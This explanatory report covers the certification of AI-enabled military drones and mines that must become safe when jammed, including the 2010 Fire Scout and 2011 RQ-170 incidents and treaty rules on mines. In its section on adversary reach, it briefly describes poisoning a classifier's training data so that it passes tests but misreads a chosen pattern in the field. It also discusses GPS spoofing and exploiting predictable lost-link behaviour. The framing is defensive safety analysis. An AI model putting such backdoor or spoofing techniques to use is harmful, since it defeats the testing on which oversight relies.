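# Certifying AI-enabled military systems that must work when communications are disrupted

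## What certification has to show when communications fail

Armed forces use uncrewed aircraft, vessels and weapons that a human operator supervises by radio, and an enemy can cut the radio link. Certification is an authority's formal decision, made before such a system goes into service, that it is acceptable for a stated use under stated conditions. If the link may fail, the authority has to be satisfied beforehand about how the system will behave when nobody can correct it. Part of that behaviour may now come from artificial intelligence (AI). Here, AI mostly means software that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule.

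Suppose an armed drone is patrolling a road near a front line. It carries one missile, and its operator has approved two vehicles as targets. Halfway through the patrol, an enemy transmitter jams the drone by flooding the control frequency with noise, so its receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal. The drone now has a lost link, a term that covers any loss of the command connection, including one caused by a broken antenna or a hill in the way. It can continue its patrol, circle and wait for the signal, return to base, land where it is, disarm the missile, or destroy itself. Someone has to choose among these options before take-off, because nobody can command the drone once the link is lost. The *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide* (US Department of Defense [DoD], 2021) illustrates what can happen otherwise with the example of a drone that loses its command link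 and flies on out of range because its navigation software holds no return points.

### The terms, applied to the drone

An *operating envelope* is the set of places, times, conditions and tasks for which the authority has approved the system. For the patrol drone, it might be a particular road, daylight, winds below a certain speed, and vehicles but not people on foot. The envelope should also specify the state of the radio link. If the authority tacitly assumed a working link, its approval does not cover the second half of the patrol.

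A *safe state* is a condition the system can enter and remain in without causing unacceptable harm. Sitting in an empty field with the missile disarmed would be one, at least on friendly territory. The system's ability to remain in that state safely matters as much as its ability to enter it. A DoD guide describes an unmanned boat that went into its preset safe state after its steering cable snapped, turning in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative, but the switch would not have worked if the boat's communications had been jammed.

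A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) applies them to military equipment. The drone's safety case might start with the claim that if the drone loses its link anywhere in the envelope, it will reach a safe state without harming bystanders. The evidence for that claim would come from flight trials against a real jammer, simulations, and an analysis of what happens when parts break. The British standard uses the term *counter-evidence* for findings that could refute a safety claim. A trial in which the drone strayed from its return route would be counter-evidence.

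*Defence in depth* means using several protective layers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. DoD recommends at least two independent safety features, any one of which can stop the weapon from firing. The drone could have a timer that starts when the link drops, a stored route home, a map boundary beyond which the missile cannot arm, and a switch that physically breaks the firing circuit.

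A *common-cause failure* is a single cause that defeats several of those layers at once. If the jammer also covers satellite navigation frequencies, the drone loses its operator, its route home and its map boundary together, because all three depend on outside radio signals. They looked separate on paper but amount to only one layer against this jammer. The timer and the physical switch still work.

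### Choosing a safe state

When part of a self-driving car fails, the safe response is usually to stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of that field, defines this aim using two sets of states. X_safe contains the states in which the vehicle meets its safety constraints, given what has failed. X_MRC, a subset of X_safe, contains the "minimal-risk conditions", typically those in which the car stands still and stays safe with no further action. A fail-safe controller has to bring the car into X_MRC in finite time without leaving X_safe. Even on the road, a driver who ignores the rules may hit the car while it is making its emergency stop.

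For the patrol drone, it is hard to say what, if anything, belongs in X_MRC. Nobody is hunting for a parked car, but the enemy would want to capture a drone that landed behind its lines. DoD points out that a captured system can reveal sensitive information and that its captors can reuse it, and in this case they would also get the missile. If the enemy does not find the drone, a civilian such as a farmer may.

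Returning to base avoids capture, but anyone who tracks the drone can find the base. DoD's guide also lists unsafe returns to base among the hazards of unmanned systems. In one example, the link drops just as the operator has energised the weapons and given the command to fire, and the drone turns for home under its lost-link orders. Under the guide, aircraft and weapons should default to "the planned or expected state", so whoever writes the plan must still decide what happens to the fire command if the link comes back.

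Continuing is the most dangerous option for bystanders, because the two approved vehicles may have driven off and a bus may have taken their place. DoD therefore recommends that after an unexpected communications failure the weapon should engage only targets that a human had already selected, and that the approval of a target should expire after a time that suits the mission. Self-destruction in the air scatters debris, and a charge that only partly works leaves unexploded ordnance behind. Waiting drains the battery and only delays the choice. Disarming is probably the least objectionable of the six, and it can be combined with any of the flight options, but it doesn't settle where the aircraft should go, and any troops who were counting on the missile lose it.

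An enemy with a jammer can trigger any automatic response to a lost link at will, a further problem that car makers seldom face. If the drone is designed to land or blow itself up when it loses its link, the enemy can make it do so by jamming. A delay helps somewhat. DoD recommends that a system revert to a safe state only after communications have been out for a predefined time, and that it be able to distinguish a planned silence from an unexpected one. But a longer delay also means a longer unsupervised flight with an armed missile, so the length of the delay is itself a safety decision.

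DoD complicates matters by defining a safe state in two ways. The body of the guide defines it as a state with acceptable risk for the current mode and environment, so "weapons armed" counts as safe while engaging a target, "except to the enemy". The glossary defines it as a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. Under the glossary definition, an armed drone over an occupied road has hardly any safe state while it is in the air. The first definition fits military use much better, but the difficulty then lies entirely in deciding what risk is "acceptable", and the developer and the certifying authority need to agree on that before the drone flies.

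The practical solution is to vary the response with the circumstances. DoD would have designers set it according to the system's location, its surroundings, any battle damage and the latest rules of engagement. Its examples of a preset course of action include moving to a safe zone and crashing in one. Our drone might return if it is over friendly ground, ditch if it is over water, and disarm in every case. Each added branch must be tested, and each depends on the drone having a correct position fix.

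### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A *fail-safe* design reverts to a known safe state after a fault. A *fail-operational* design keeps performing its function, because stopping would be dangerous or would lose the mission. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) covers both strategies in a scheme with four conditions: the system is working, it has an internal error, it has failed safely, or it has failed unsafely. Fault tolerance returns the system from error to working order. If that doesn't work, failure management is meant to make the failure a safe one, as when a faulty train comes to a halt. An aircraft can't safely halt in mid-air, so its flight controls have to tolerate faults at least until it lands.

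Military users often want more than that. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue that in defence a degraded system that keeps operating is often preferable to one that halts, since inaction can itself be a mission failure. They also hold that an autonomous system must be able to abort its mission independently when communications fail. A system can meet both demands only if someone has decided when each applies. They propose adjusting the accepted level of risk while the system is running, but a certifier has reason to be uneasy about this because the certificate was supposed to fix that level.

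Assigning the two properties to different parts of a system can ease the conflict. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) does this for a group of search drones. A drone with a critical fault abandons its task and returns to base if it can still navigate and steer. Otherwise, it makes an emergency landing. If it lands or stops communicating, the remaining drones divide its search area among themselves. Each drone is therefore fail-safe, while the swarm is fail-operational. The patrol drone could be divided in a similar way, with flight controls that keep working through a fault and a firing circuit that disconnects at the first sign of one. But no such division can make an emergency landing safe when armed people are waiting below.

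### What learned behaviour adds

So far nothing in the drone's predicament depends on AI. A timer and a list of waypoints would face the same choices. To see what changes, it helps to know the ordinary route to approval, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out in eight steps:

1. Engineers describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. They state what the system is to achieve there.
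3. They look for circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. They write safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates.
5. They check that those requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. They specify how the system will work.
7. They verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. They assemble the whole into a safety case, on which an authority decides whether to permit operation.

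Bloomfield and Rushby report that in civil aviation no accident of a modern aircraft has been traced to a failure of verification, the seventh step. They say the problems have come from gaps in the requirements, the fifth step. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements had not dealt with the fault of a single sensor. The choice among the drone's six options belongs to this error-prone early part of the process. If the lost-link orders are wrong, a drone can carry them out flawlessly and still land in a schoolyard.

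Machine learning weakens the sixth and seventh steps, which used to be reliable. Suppose the drone uses a trained image classifier to tell military trucks from civilian ones. The developers trained it on examples because nobody can fully describe what a military truck looks like from every angle in every light, so they have no complete specification to check the classifier against. They also cannot follow how it works by inspecting it, as they could with conventional code. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that it is currently infeasible to understand such components well enough to verify them. They consider proposals for AI with mathematical safety guarantees speculative.

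Testing may be enough for everyday risks, but ruling out much rarer failures takes too many trials. Bloomfield and Rushby use "assured" for claims such as no more than one harmful failure in a million demands, and the most critical conventional systems have to do about a thousand times better. If each trial is independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, a tester needs about three million failure-free trials to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Running that many trials on an armed drone under jamming is impractical. Simulation can provide them, but the claim then depends on how closely the simulation resembles the battlefield.

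The other weak point is that learned components tend to perform worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. DoD lists the gap between training data and real mission data as a concern for unmanned systems. Snow or smoke may cause that gap, and an enemy can cause it deliberately with paint and netting. DoD suggests defining the bounds within which a model's predictions deserve confidence and passing anything outside them to a human. This is a reasonable precaution for a drone with a working radio, but a jammed drone cannot reach a human, so the learned component loses its backup even though it is the component that most needs one.

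Bloomfield and Rushby would put as little trust as possible in the AI and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify by conventional means. Some guards, such as a countdown or a locked firing circuit, need no AI, but they concede that many do, because those guards have to perceive the surroundings to judge whether an action is safe. Flying to a stored point takes very little perception if navigation still works, while landing in a field only when it is free of people takes much more. A safe state that looks better on humanitarian grounds may therefore be harder to certify.

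Approval also has to remain valid when the software changes. DoD notes that if a machine keeps learning after it has been validated, its new behaviour voids the validation, and it wants learned changes kept out of safety functions until someone has validated them. Sofia and colleagues expect that a platform certified in 2025 will have to run models trained on data from 2040 without full recertification. They propose re-examining only the parts of the safety argument that an update affects, which assumes that someone can trace what a retrained model affects.

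### Safe, lawful and effective

A weapon like this raises three questions that people often conflate: whether it is safe for its own side and for bystanders, whether its use of force is lawful, and whether it works. The British standard largely separates them. The Ministry of Defence defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, and an accident as an event that causes *unintended* harm to a person. If a missile kills the soldier the operator aimed it at, that is not an accident in this sense. The law of armed conflict determines whether the operator was entitled to kill him. A strike can be unlawful even if every component worked perfectly, for instance because the expected civilian deaths were excessive in relation to the military gain.

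Effectiveness is a separate question from safety and law. A drone that disarms and lands at the first sign of interference may be very safe over friendly ground, but it is useless on a heavily jammed front. The Ministry of Defence's safety standard covers effectiveness and survivability only where risk to life results. For example, if a drone protecting a convoy fails to work, its failure can kill the people in the trucks. The cases below are mainly about safety, and they discuss law and effectiveness where a case depends on them.

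Security is harder to leave out. Bloomfield and Rushby use "safety" for the harm a system may do to its environment and "security" for the harm the environment may do to the system. Jamming involves both, because the enemy interferes with the drone, which may then hurt a third party. Civil engineers use a related concept, the *design basis*, which is the set of faults, accidents and attacks that a licensed design must be shown to withstand. For a drone in wartime, the worst of these come from an opponent who can study the design and change tactics.

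An assessor can ask the same three questions about a naval mine, a rocket or a nuclear reactor as about the patrol drone. How does it reach a safe state without outside communication? What evidence supports the claim that it will? Under the argument's assumptions, what can an adversary reach: the signals, the scene in front of the sensors, the software and data, or the hardware?

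## Two drones that lost their links, in 2010 and 2011

In August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a helicopter drone over Maryland, and the aircraft flew towards Washington. In late 2011 American operators lost control of a stealth reconnaissance drone over western Afghanistan, and Iran obtained it almost intact. Both aircraft carried instructions for what to do if they lost their link, but a software fault kept the first from following them. Nobody has publicly established why the second came down in Iran, but by one account an enemy jammed it specifically to trigger those instructions.

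### A helicopter heading for Washington

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter that Northrop Grumman built for the Navy. It is nearly 24 feet long and weighs 3,150 pounds (about 1,430 kg) fully loaded, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. On 2 August 2010, one was on a routine test flight from the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010), citing a Navy statement, reported that its operators lost the link about 75 minutes after take-off. The Navy had programmed the aircraft to return to base if it lost the link, but it veered north-west instead.

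The drone flew 23 miles (37 km) before its operators regained control. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* puts it at 2,000 feet and inside the outer ring of the restricted zone around the capital, with no reported conflicts with other aircraft. In CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, a Navy spokesman said the drone was out of contact for about 20 minutes and was about 40 miles from Washington. ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) puts the time without contact at roughly 30 minutes. If the Navy's figures are right, the drone averaged about 69 miles an hour and, at that speed, was about 35 minutes from the city.

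Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who commanded North American air defence, later described his choice to reporters in AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010). He could let the drone run out of fuel and hope it came down in a farmer's field, or he could shoot it down, preferably not over a populated area. His command was about to scramble F-16 fighters when it learned that the operators had regained control, although he said the military was "not close" to firing. These poor options were much the same as the patrol drone's, except that an officer had to weigh them while the aircraft was on its way.

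The operators regained control of the Fire Scout by switching to a second ground control station, so the aircraft's own receiver was evidently still working. They landed it at Webster Field, an airfield belonging to the same base. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports, without naming a source, that a command reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine. If that is correct, the fault lay in the switch from one mode to the other, and each mode may have worked well on its own. The Navy restricted the fleet's flying and modified the software.

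The Navy had evidence that the procedure worked. In June 2003, also at Webster Field, testers cut the links to an earlier model, the RQ-8A. It flew back to a preset spot, landed and shut itself down without any communication, as SpaceWar's *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown* (2003) describes. Before the incident, the MQ-8B had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar one. But flight hours are a poor measure of the procedure's reliability, because they don't show how often the link dropped or what the aircraft was doing when it did.

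Timing faults are especially easy to miss. Suppose, for illustration, that the software is vulnerable for a tenth of a second each time the link drops, and that a command arrives about once a minute. Then roughly one lost link in 600 will trigger the fault. A test programme with 50 deliberate cut-offs would miss it about 92 per cent of the time, since (599/600)^50 ≈ 0.92.

A dispute over the Fire Scout's test results the following year shows how easily people confuse effectiveness with safety. A Pentagon tester had counted a mission as incomplete if the data link dropped for five minutes in five hours, and the admiral defending the programme rejected that standard, according to Breaking Defense (2011). He had a point about effectiveness, because a reconnaissance flight can still be useful with a five-minute gap. For safety, however, every dropout long enough to start the lost-link procedure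 tests that procedure, which failed after a single dropout on the flight of 2 August.

### What a lost-link procedure depends on

The most common response to a lost link is to "go home", according to StrategyPage's *AWOL UAV Syndrome* (2017). The details differ between aircraft, but a full procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. Detect the loss. A timer restarts with every valid message, and the aircraft declares the link lost when the timer runs out. This depends on telling a valid message from noise or a forgery. It also depends on a rule for half-broken links, where the aircraft can receive but not transmit, or the reverse.
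2. Wait out the preset delay. Whatever the aircraft was doing when the link dropped must be safe to continue for that long.
3. Climb or hold. Many control radios need a clear line of sight, so a climb may restore contact, while circling keeps the aircraft in a predictable place. Both need a sound altitude reading, and other traffic has to stay clear.
4. Follow a stored route. The aircraft needs to know its position, and it needs enough fuel for the wind it meets. Someone must also have updated the route since the last change in the airspace or the front line.
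5. Land or end the flight. Landing requires a site that is clear and a way of finding it accurately. Ending the flight, for example by stopping the engine or releasing a parachute, requires an area where the wreck will hurt nobody.

The second step can go wrong within seconds. AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, investigated an MQ-9 Reaper that crashed during take-off in June 2021. The aircraft was pulling to the left, and the pilot was correcting this when the signal from the aircraft dropped. The pull continued, and the Reaper ran off the side of the runway. Its software was designed to continue a take-off without the pilot once it had passed certain trigger points. That rule makes sense for an aircraft moving too fast to stop, but it works only if the aircraft is pointing down the runway.

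If a failure occurs later in the sequence, a drone can fly a long way. StrategyPage describes an Army RQ-7, a small reconnaissance drone with about nine hours' endurance, that a hiker found in remote mountains about 1,000 kilometres from where the Army had lost it. There was no fire, so it had apparently flown until its fuel ran out. The Register also mentions a Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its lost-link routine and had to be shot down by a crewed American fighter before it crossed the border.

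NATO's airworthiness standard for larger fixed-wing military drones, STANAG 4671, requires parts of this sequence. The developer must set out a lost-link strategy and have it approved, the drone must try to regain the link by itself, and the crew must get a clear warning when the link is lost. The system also needs an emergency recovery capability, which can be a means of ending the flight at once or a procedure, automatic if necessary, that reduces the danger to people on the ground. This capability must work throughout the flight envelope, and the design must guard against setting it off by accident.

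STANAG 4671 did not cover helicopters such as the Fire Scout. More importantly, the standard as NATO first issued it expressly excluded weapons release, any flight whose course the crew cannot predict, and the security of the command link against deliberate interference. A drone could therefore meet the standard in full without anyone having checked how it would behave when jammed.

### The drone that Iran put on television

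On 4 December 2011 Iran claimed to have shot down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone made by Lockheed Martin. ISAF (2011), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, said the same day that Iran might be referring to an unarmed American drone whose operators had lost control of it over western Afghanistan late the previous week. AIN (2011) reported that Iranian television showed an almost intact airframe on 8 December. Martinez (2011) reported in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* that, according to American officials, the drone had been on a CIA mission. The United States later asked for it back. The loss of control and Iran's possession of the aircraft are therefore well established.

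The cause is disputed. A Pentagon spokesman said there was no sign of "hostile activity of any kind", and officials treated the loss as an accident with a malfunctioning drone, without saying what had malfunctioned. Iran first said it had shot the drone down, then within days credited its electronic warfare unit. An Iranian engineer later told The Christian Science Monitor anonymously that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which sent it into autopilot and towards its home base in Afghanistan. He said Iran had then supplied false satellite navigation signals, a technique called spoofing, so that the drone landed in Iran as though it had reached its base.

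Most of the specialists cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought a mechanical or other failure was more likely than a hijacking. Dennis Gormley, an expert on uncrewed aircraft at the University of Pittsburgh, doubted that Iran's air defences could even have found a stealth drone. Others said that jamming an encrypted signal for long at high altitude is difficult, and that forging one is harder still. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, thought a hijacking was barely possible if Russia or China had helped. American engineers also objected that the RQ-170 steered mainly by inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own measured movements without any outside signal.

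The engineer had attributed the damage to the drone's underside to a slight difference in altitude between the real base and the landing place. Todd Humphreys, who studies satellite navigation security at the University of Texas, called this "nonsense" in UAS Vision's *Experts Sceptical About Iran’s GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*, because anyone able to deceive the receiver in the way described could have controlled the altitude too. In the same article, Richard Langley of the University of New Brunswick gave the best reason to take the hacking claim seriously. He said that the drone would have been much easier to deceive if its designers had let it fall back on the unencrypted civil signal when it lost the military one. Whether they had done so is not public.

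The malfunction theory also has a problem, because if only the link had failed, the autopilot should have flown the drone back to Afghanistan. Something else must have failed as well, such as the engine, the navigation or the return procedure. Iran argued that a crash would have done more damage, but several experts replied that the Iranians had hidden the landing gear from view. On either account, the lost-link procedure did not bring the aircraft back.

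The Texas group soon showed that part of the Iranian story was feasible against an easier target. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes their June 2012 tests on a small civil helicopter drone in New Mexico, conducted at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The drone was hovering at about 60 feet when false signals from a transmitter about 620 metres away made its receiver report that it was rising. The autopilot then drove it downwards, and a safety pilot stood by to catch it. The tests demonstrated short-term control of a drone that relied on civil signals, but they did not involve an encrypted receiver. Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" and noted that steering a deceived drone precisely is far harder than making it crash. An intact landing on foreign soil would have needed precise steering.

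### How much an opponent can reach

The Fire Scout failure did not involve an opponent. An ordinary fault is enough to break a safety case's assumption that the software will carry out the lost-link plan whatever else is happening. More testing helps, as does analysis of every order in which events can arrive. Civil certification mostly deals with failures of this sort and can reasonably treat them as chance events.

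Engineers may have used peacetime flights to estimate how often the link drops and how often satellite navigation drops at the same time. Both estimates depend on outages happening by chance, so they are worthless against an opponent who jams signals. Jamming outages occur where the enemy is and last as long as the enemy likes, and a jammer can be a common cause of the loss of both signals.

A drone cannot be assumed to detect when it is being deceived. Software can respond to a jammed receiver because it reports no position, but a deceived receiver reports a wrong position while appearing to work normally, as the one in New Mexico did. An opponent can also mislead a camera with decoys, without interfering with any radio signal. The drone may then follow its return procedure exactly as specified and end up in the wrong country.

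An opponent might also get at the software, the training data or a supplier. The certificate covers the particular system the authority assessed, so it is worth something only if the aircraft in the field matches that system. Someone who can alter the training data of an image classifier might make it behave normally in every acceptance test but misread one chosen pattern in service. A clean test record is then weak evidence, because the tests never included that pattern. The Christian Science Monitor describes a more ordinary example from 2011, when a virus at an American air base recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying Predator and Reaper drones. Malicious software can therefore reach the ground side of the link, which a safety case for the aircraft alone may leave out.

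Finally, the opponent may have captured a drone. A safety case often relies tacitly on opponents knowing little about the design, such as how long the drone waits before turning for home or the order in which it tries its navigation sources. Anyone with a captured drone can study these details at leisure and practise against them. The Iranian engineer said his team had learned from drones that Iran had captured or shot down in earlier years, which is plausible even if the rest of his account is not. The capture of one drone therefore weakens the safety case for every other drone of its type.

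This order is only approximate. An enemy may learn a drone's shape and materials from its wreckage without breaking its encryption, and a corrupt supplier may know the software but have no means of jamming. A safety case can still specify the highest level on the scale at which its argument holds. One that covers faults and brief jamming is adequate, provided that nobody uses the drone against an enemy who can spoof.

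### The enemy chooses the moment

The Iranian engineer's reasoning holds even if the events he described did not happen. In his account, jamming the link was useful because it triggered a response that his side could predict. The patrol drone has the same weakness.

Suppose a drone's route has 100 equal stretches, and its programmed descent ends in an empty field on 99 of them and beside an enemy post on the other. If links fail at random, about one lost link in a hundred will put the drone beside the enemy post, and an authority might accept that risk. But an enemy who can jam anywhere on the route will choose the bad stretch every time. If h_i is the harm from losing the link on stretch i, an assessor can use the average of the h_i for random faults but needs the largest h_i for this enemy.

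Real jammers have limited power, find high-flying aircraft harder to reach, and give away their position if they keep transmitting. The proper figure therefore lies somewhere between the average and the maximum, and the assessor needs a map of where jammers might plausibly be to determine it. Intelligence staff have to supply that map, which goes out of date much faster than an airworthiness certificate.

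An enemy can also interrupt a fleet's links repeatedly. In the illustration above, a timing fault affects one lost link in 600, so the enemy has an even chance of triggering it after a little over 400 interruptions, without knowing in advance that it exists. A fault that an ordinary test programme would probably miss is therefore quite likely to appear during a campaign, in a place where the enemy is watching.

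One option is to make the drone's behavior depend as little as possible on when it loses the signal. The drone could fly a complete planned mission, including the return, and use the link only to receive changes to the plan. Jamming would then stop the operator from intervening, and might disarm the weapon, but it would not change the drone's route, so the enemy would lose most of its ability to steer the aircraft. The drawback is a long flight without supervision. A drone due to land in two hours would keep flying until then, even if it had lost the link because of an onboard fault such as a radio fire.

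### Finding the way without satellites

Jamming and spoofing satellite signals achieve much less against a drone that can navigate without them. Inertial navigation, the oldest method, gives an enemy nothing to jam, but it drifts. The system adds up measured accelerations to get speed and then position, so a small constant error b in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of about ½bt² over a short time t. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, a drone is about 180 metres out after ten minutes, which is accurate enough to head for friendly territory but not to find a runway.

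A drone can also check its navigation sources against each other and stop using the satellite receiver when they disagree. Shepard and colleagues proposed a licensing test along these lines for civil drones over 18 pounds. The drone would face four standard spoofing attacks in a laboratory and pass if each attack either had no effect or set off its detector. The drone should also have a mode that works without satellite navigation. Assessors can repeat such a test on any design, which makes it much better than relying on their opinions. But Shepard and colleagues admit that no defence is foolproof, and a military opponent could devise an attack that the test doesn't cover.

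Cameras can correct inertial drift by matching the ground below against stored images, and recognition software can pick out a landing site or a target. Over open water, there is little to match. Deliberate deception is a worse problem, because the enemy manipulates the features that the software uses. Laboratory work since the late 2010s has shown that printed patterns can make image classifiers mislabel objects. Navigation is probably more robust than recognition, because a false match has to stay consistent with the aircraft's measured movement over many frames. Recognition may depend on a few frames showing a single object that the enemy has had time to prepare.

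Recent field evidence concerns jamming more than deceived cameras. In late June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, ran a four-day trial in Alaska in which five companies flew drones and tested radios against simulated electronic warfare. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that the companies struggled at first to hold targets and follow their routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature. Several improved within days. Most of the firms had never flown their systems outside a laboratory before. The systems were prototypes, and the article gives no failure rates, so it cannot support a claim about fielded systems. It does show that some developers had little experience of the conditions that a lost-link argument must address. That experience is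 hard to get in the United States because tests that interfere with satellite navigation or communications need official approval.

Sofia and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that civil industry's methods for learned components still need validation under adversarial conditions. They link AI-enabled navigation in Ukraine to substantial gains in mission effectiveness, but those gains do not show what happens to the drones that go astray. Their timetable puts an open robustness benchmark in 2027 to 2029, followed by trials under real operational conditions. Even with a good benchmark, a failure rate measured on a fixed set of deceptive images is little guide to how a model will perform against an opponent who has a copy of it and can keep searching for an image that works.

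### Landing where the enemy cannot follow

Planners can choose return routes and landing sites for security as well as safety. A drone might fly to a point well inside friendly territory before turning for its base, so that an observer at the front learns little from its course. It might also store several landing sites and choose one based on its position and fuel. These measures reduce what an enemy gains by jamming. But a detour uses fuel, each extra site needs a survey and tests, and a site under friendly control at take-off may be under enemy control by evening. The drone also carries a secret list of sites, which anyone who captures it may be able to read.

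Erasing sensitive data is one answer to that. A drone that encrypts everything it stores only has to destroy the key, which takes a fraction of a second. Deciding when to destroy it is harder. If the drone erases its routes as soon as the link drops, it cannot follow them home, and anyone who jams the link can wipe its memory. If it waits until it is on the ground, a crash may cut the power first. A timer or a sensor that detects someone opening the casing avoids both problems, but it needs a battery that survives the crash. Erasure can also deprive accident investigators of the flight record, and without such records the Navy might not have found the Fire Scout's fault.

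Anti-tamper design is the wider effort to make captured equipment slow and costly to exploit. Designers may seal electronics so that opening them ruins the contents, or split a function between parts so that no single part reveals how it works. These measures mostly delay exploitation rather than prevent it. They can also hinder safety assessors, who want to inspect the protected components, and mechanics, who have to repair them in the field.

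Such measures cannot hide an aircraft's shape. In 2012 Iran said it had extracted all the RQ-170's data. American officials doubted this because the drone had precautions against such an event. Two years later Iran displayed a copy that people familiar with the original called a mock-up. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as a copy of the RQ-170, according to a Washington Post report that appears in University of Plymouth's *THE DRONE SHOT DOWN BY ISRAEL WAS AN IRANIAN COPY* (2018). Outside experts agreed that its shape strongly resembled an Iranian model based on the captured aircraft, but the Israeli military's spokesman said he could not confirm the model while examination of the debris continued.

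## Mines that must become harmless on their own

Mines pose a simpler version of the problem of a drone that loses its link, because a mine only has to stop being dangerous where it is, while the drone has to go somewhere. Hardly anyone supervises mines by radio, and the people who laid them may be dead or in retreat by the time a fishing boat or a farmer encounters one. Governments have been writing rules about this for more than a century, so mines are probably the oldest weapons that the law requires to reach a safe state without communication.

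### The one-hour rule of 1907

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers automatic contact mines at sea, which explode when a ship touches them. Article I forbids states to lay unanchored mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also requires that anchored mines become harmless as soon as they break loose and that torpedoes become harmless when they miss.

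A weapon can detect each of these conditions without outside help. A clock can measure the hour, a switch can open when the mooring cable goes slack, and a torpedo can flood and sink when its engine stops. The rule for unanchored mines is the most similar to a drone's lost-link procedure because its clock starts when human control ends. Unlike the drone's planners, the drafters allowed only one outcome after the delay, which is that the mine becomes harmless. They also set no acceptable failure rate and required no test, so a navy could claim compliance based only on a design drawing.

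The convention applied only if every country fighting in a war was a party to it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise without contact. The article still concludes that the convention has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

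### Ten per cent after 30 days, one in a thousand after 120

In 1996, states set a numerical standard for land mines by amending Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and booby-traps. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) distinguishes three ways a mine can stop working on its own. A *self-destruction* mechanism blows up the mine. A *self-neutralization* mechanism makes it inoperable but leaves it in place. In *self-deactivation*, the mine stops working because it has irreversibly used up a component it needs, such as a battery.

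The Technical Annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup feature that deactivates it, and the two features together must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 working after 120 days. Hand-laid mines must meet the same limits unless they are inside a fenced and guarded area.

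Out of 10,000 activated mines, then, up to 1,000 may outlast the first mechanism, but no more than ten may still work after 120 days. The backup may therefore fail in at most 1 per cent of the mines that reach it:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

A manufacturer can estimate how many mines will stay live by multiplying the self-destruct mechanism's failure rate by the backup's failure rate on ordinary mines, but only if the two mechanisms fail independently. If 10 per cent of mines fail to self-destruct and the backup fails in 1 per cent, this method predicts ten live mines in every 10,000. If the mechanisms share a weakness, however, all 100 expected backup failures could be among the 1,000 mines that failed to self-destruct, leaving 100 live mines.

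A tester would have to leave about 3,000 mines for 120 days, and find none still live, to show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 remain live. The protocol doesn't require such a test. It sets requirements for how mines must be "designed and constructed", and leaves governments to report on the steps they have taken. Its percentages also cover only *activated* mines, so they exclude any mine that never armed properly, even though it still contains explosive.

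### Why a flat battery is a different kind of backup

A self-destruct timer has to keep counting, send a signal at the right moment and set off a detonator. If any of these steps fails, the mine stays live. A second timer would have to do the same things, possibly with the same type of chip from the same factory and the same detonator, so cold or a hard landing could stop both.

A mine that needs electricity to sense a footstep and fire cannot fire once its battery is flat, even if its timer has failed. Most faults that drain the battery early also make the mine safe sooner. The dangerous fault is a battery that lasts too long, and engineers can limit that risk by fitting a small one. The battery's failures therefore have largely different causes from the timer's, which makes it more reasonable to multiply the two failure probabilities, though both mechanisms still depend on the designer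 having understood the circuit.

The method works only for mines that need electricity to explode. A purely mechanical mine may stay live for decades. A mine with a flat battery still contains its explosive and looks exactly like a live one, so a farmer cannot safely plough around it. Anti-handling devices explode when someone tampers with a mine, and the protocol forbids any that can still work after the mine itself has stopped working.

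GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how American scatterable mines combine both mechanisms. A mine arms only after it receives two separate signals at launch, usually a physical one, such as spin, and an electronic one. After a delay, it tests its circuits, and about 0.5 per cent of mines fail this test and blow up at once. The rest are set for a fixed period, usually four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and explode when 80 to 100 per cent of that time has passed. If a mine fails to explode, its battery should be dead within 120 days.

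### The count in Kuwait

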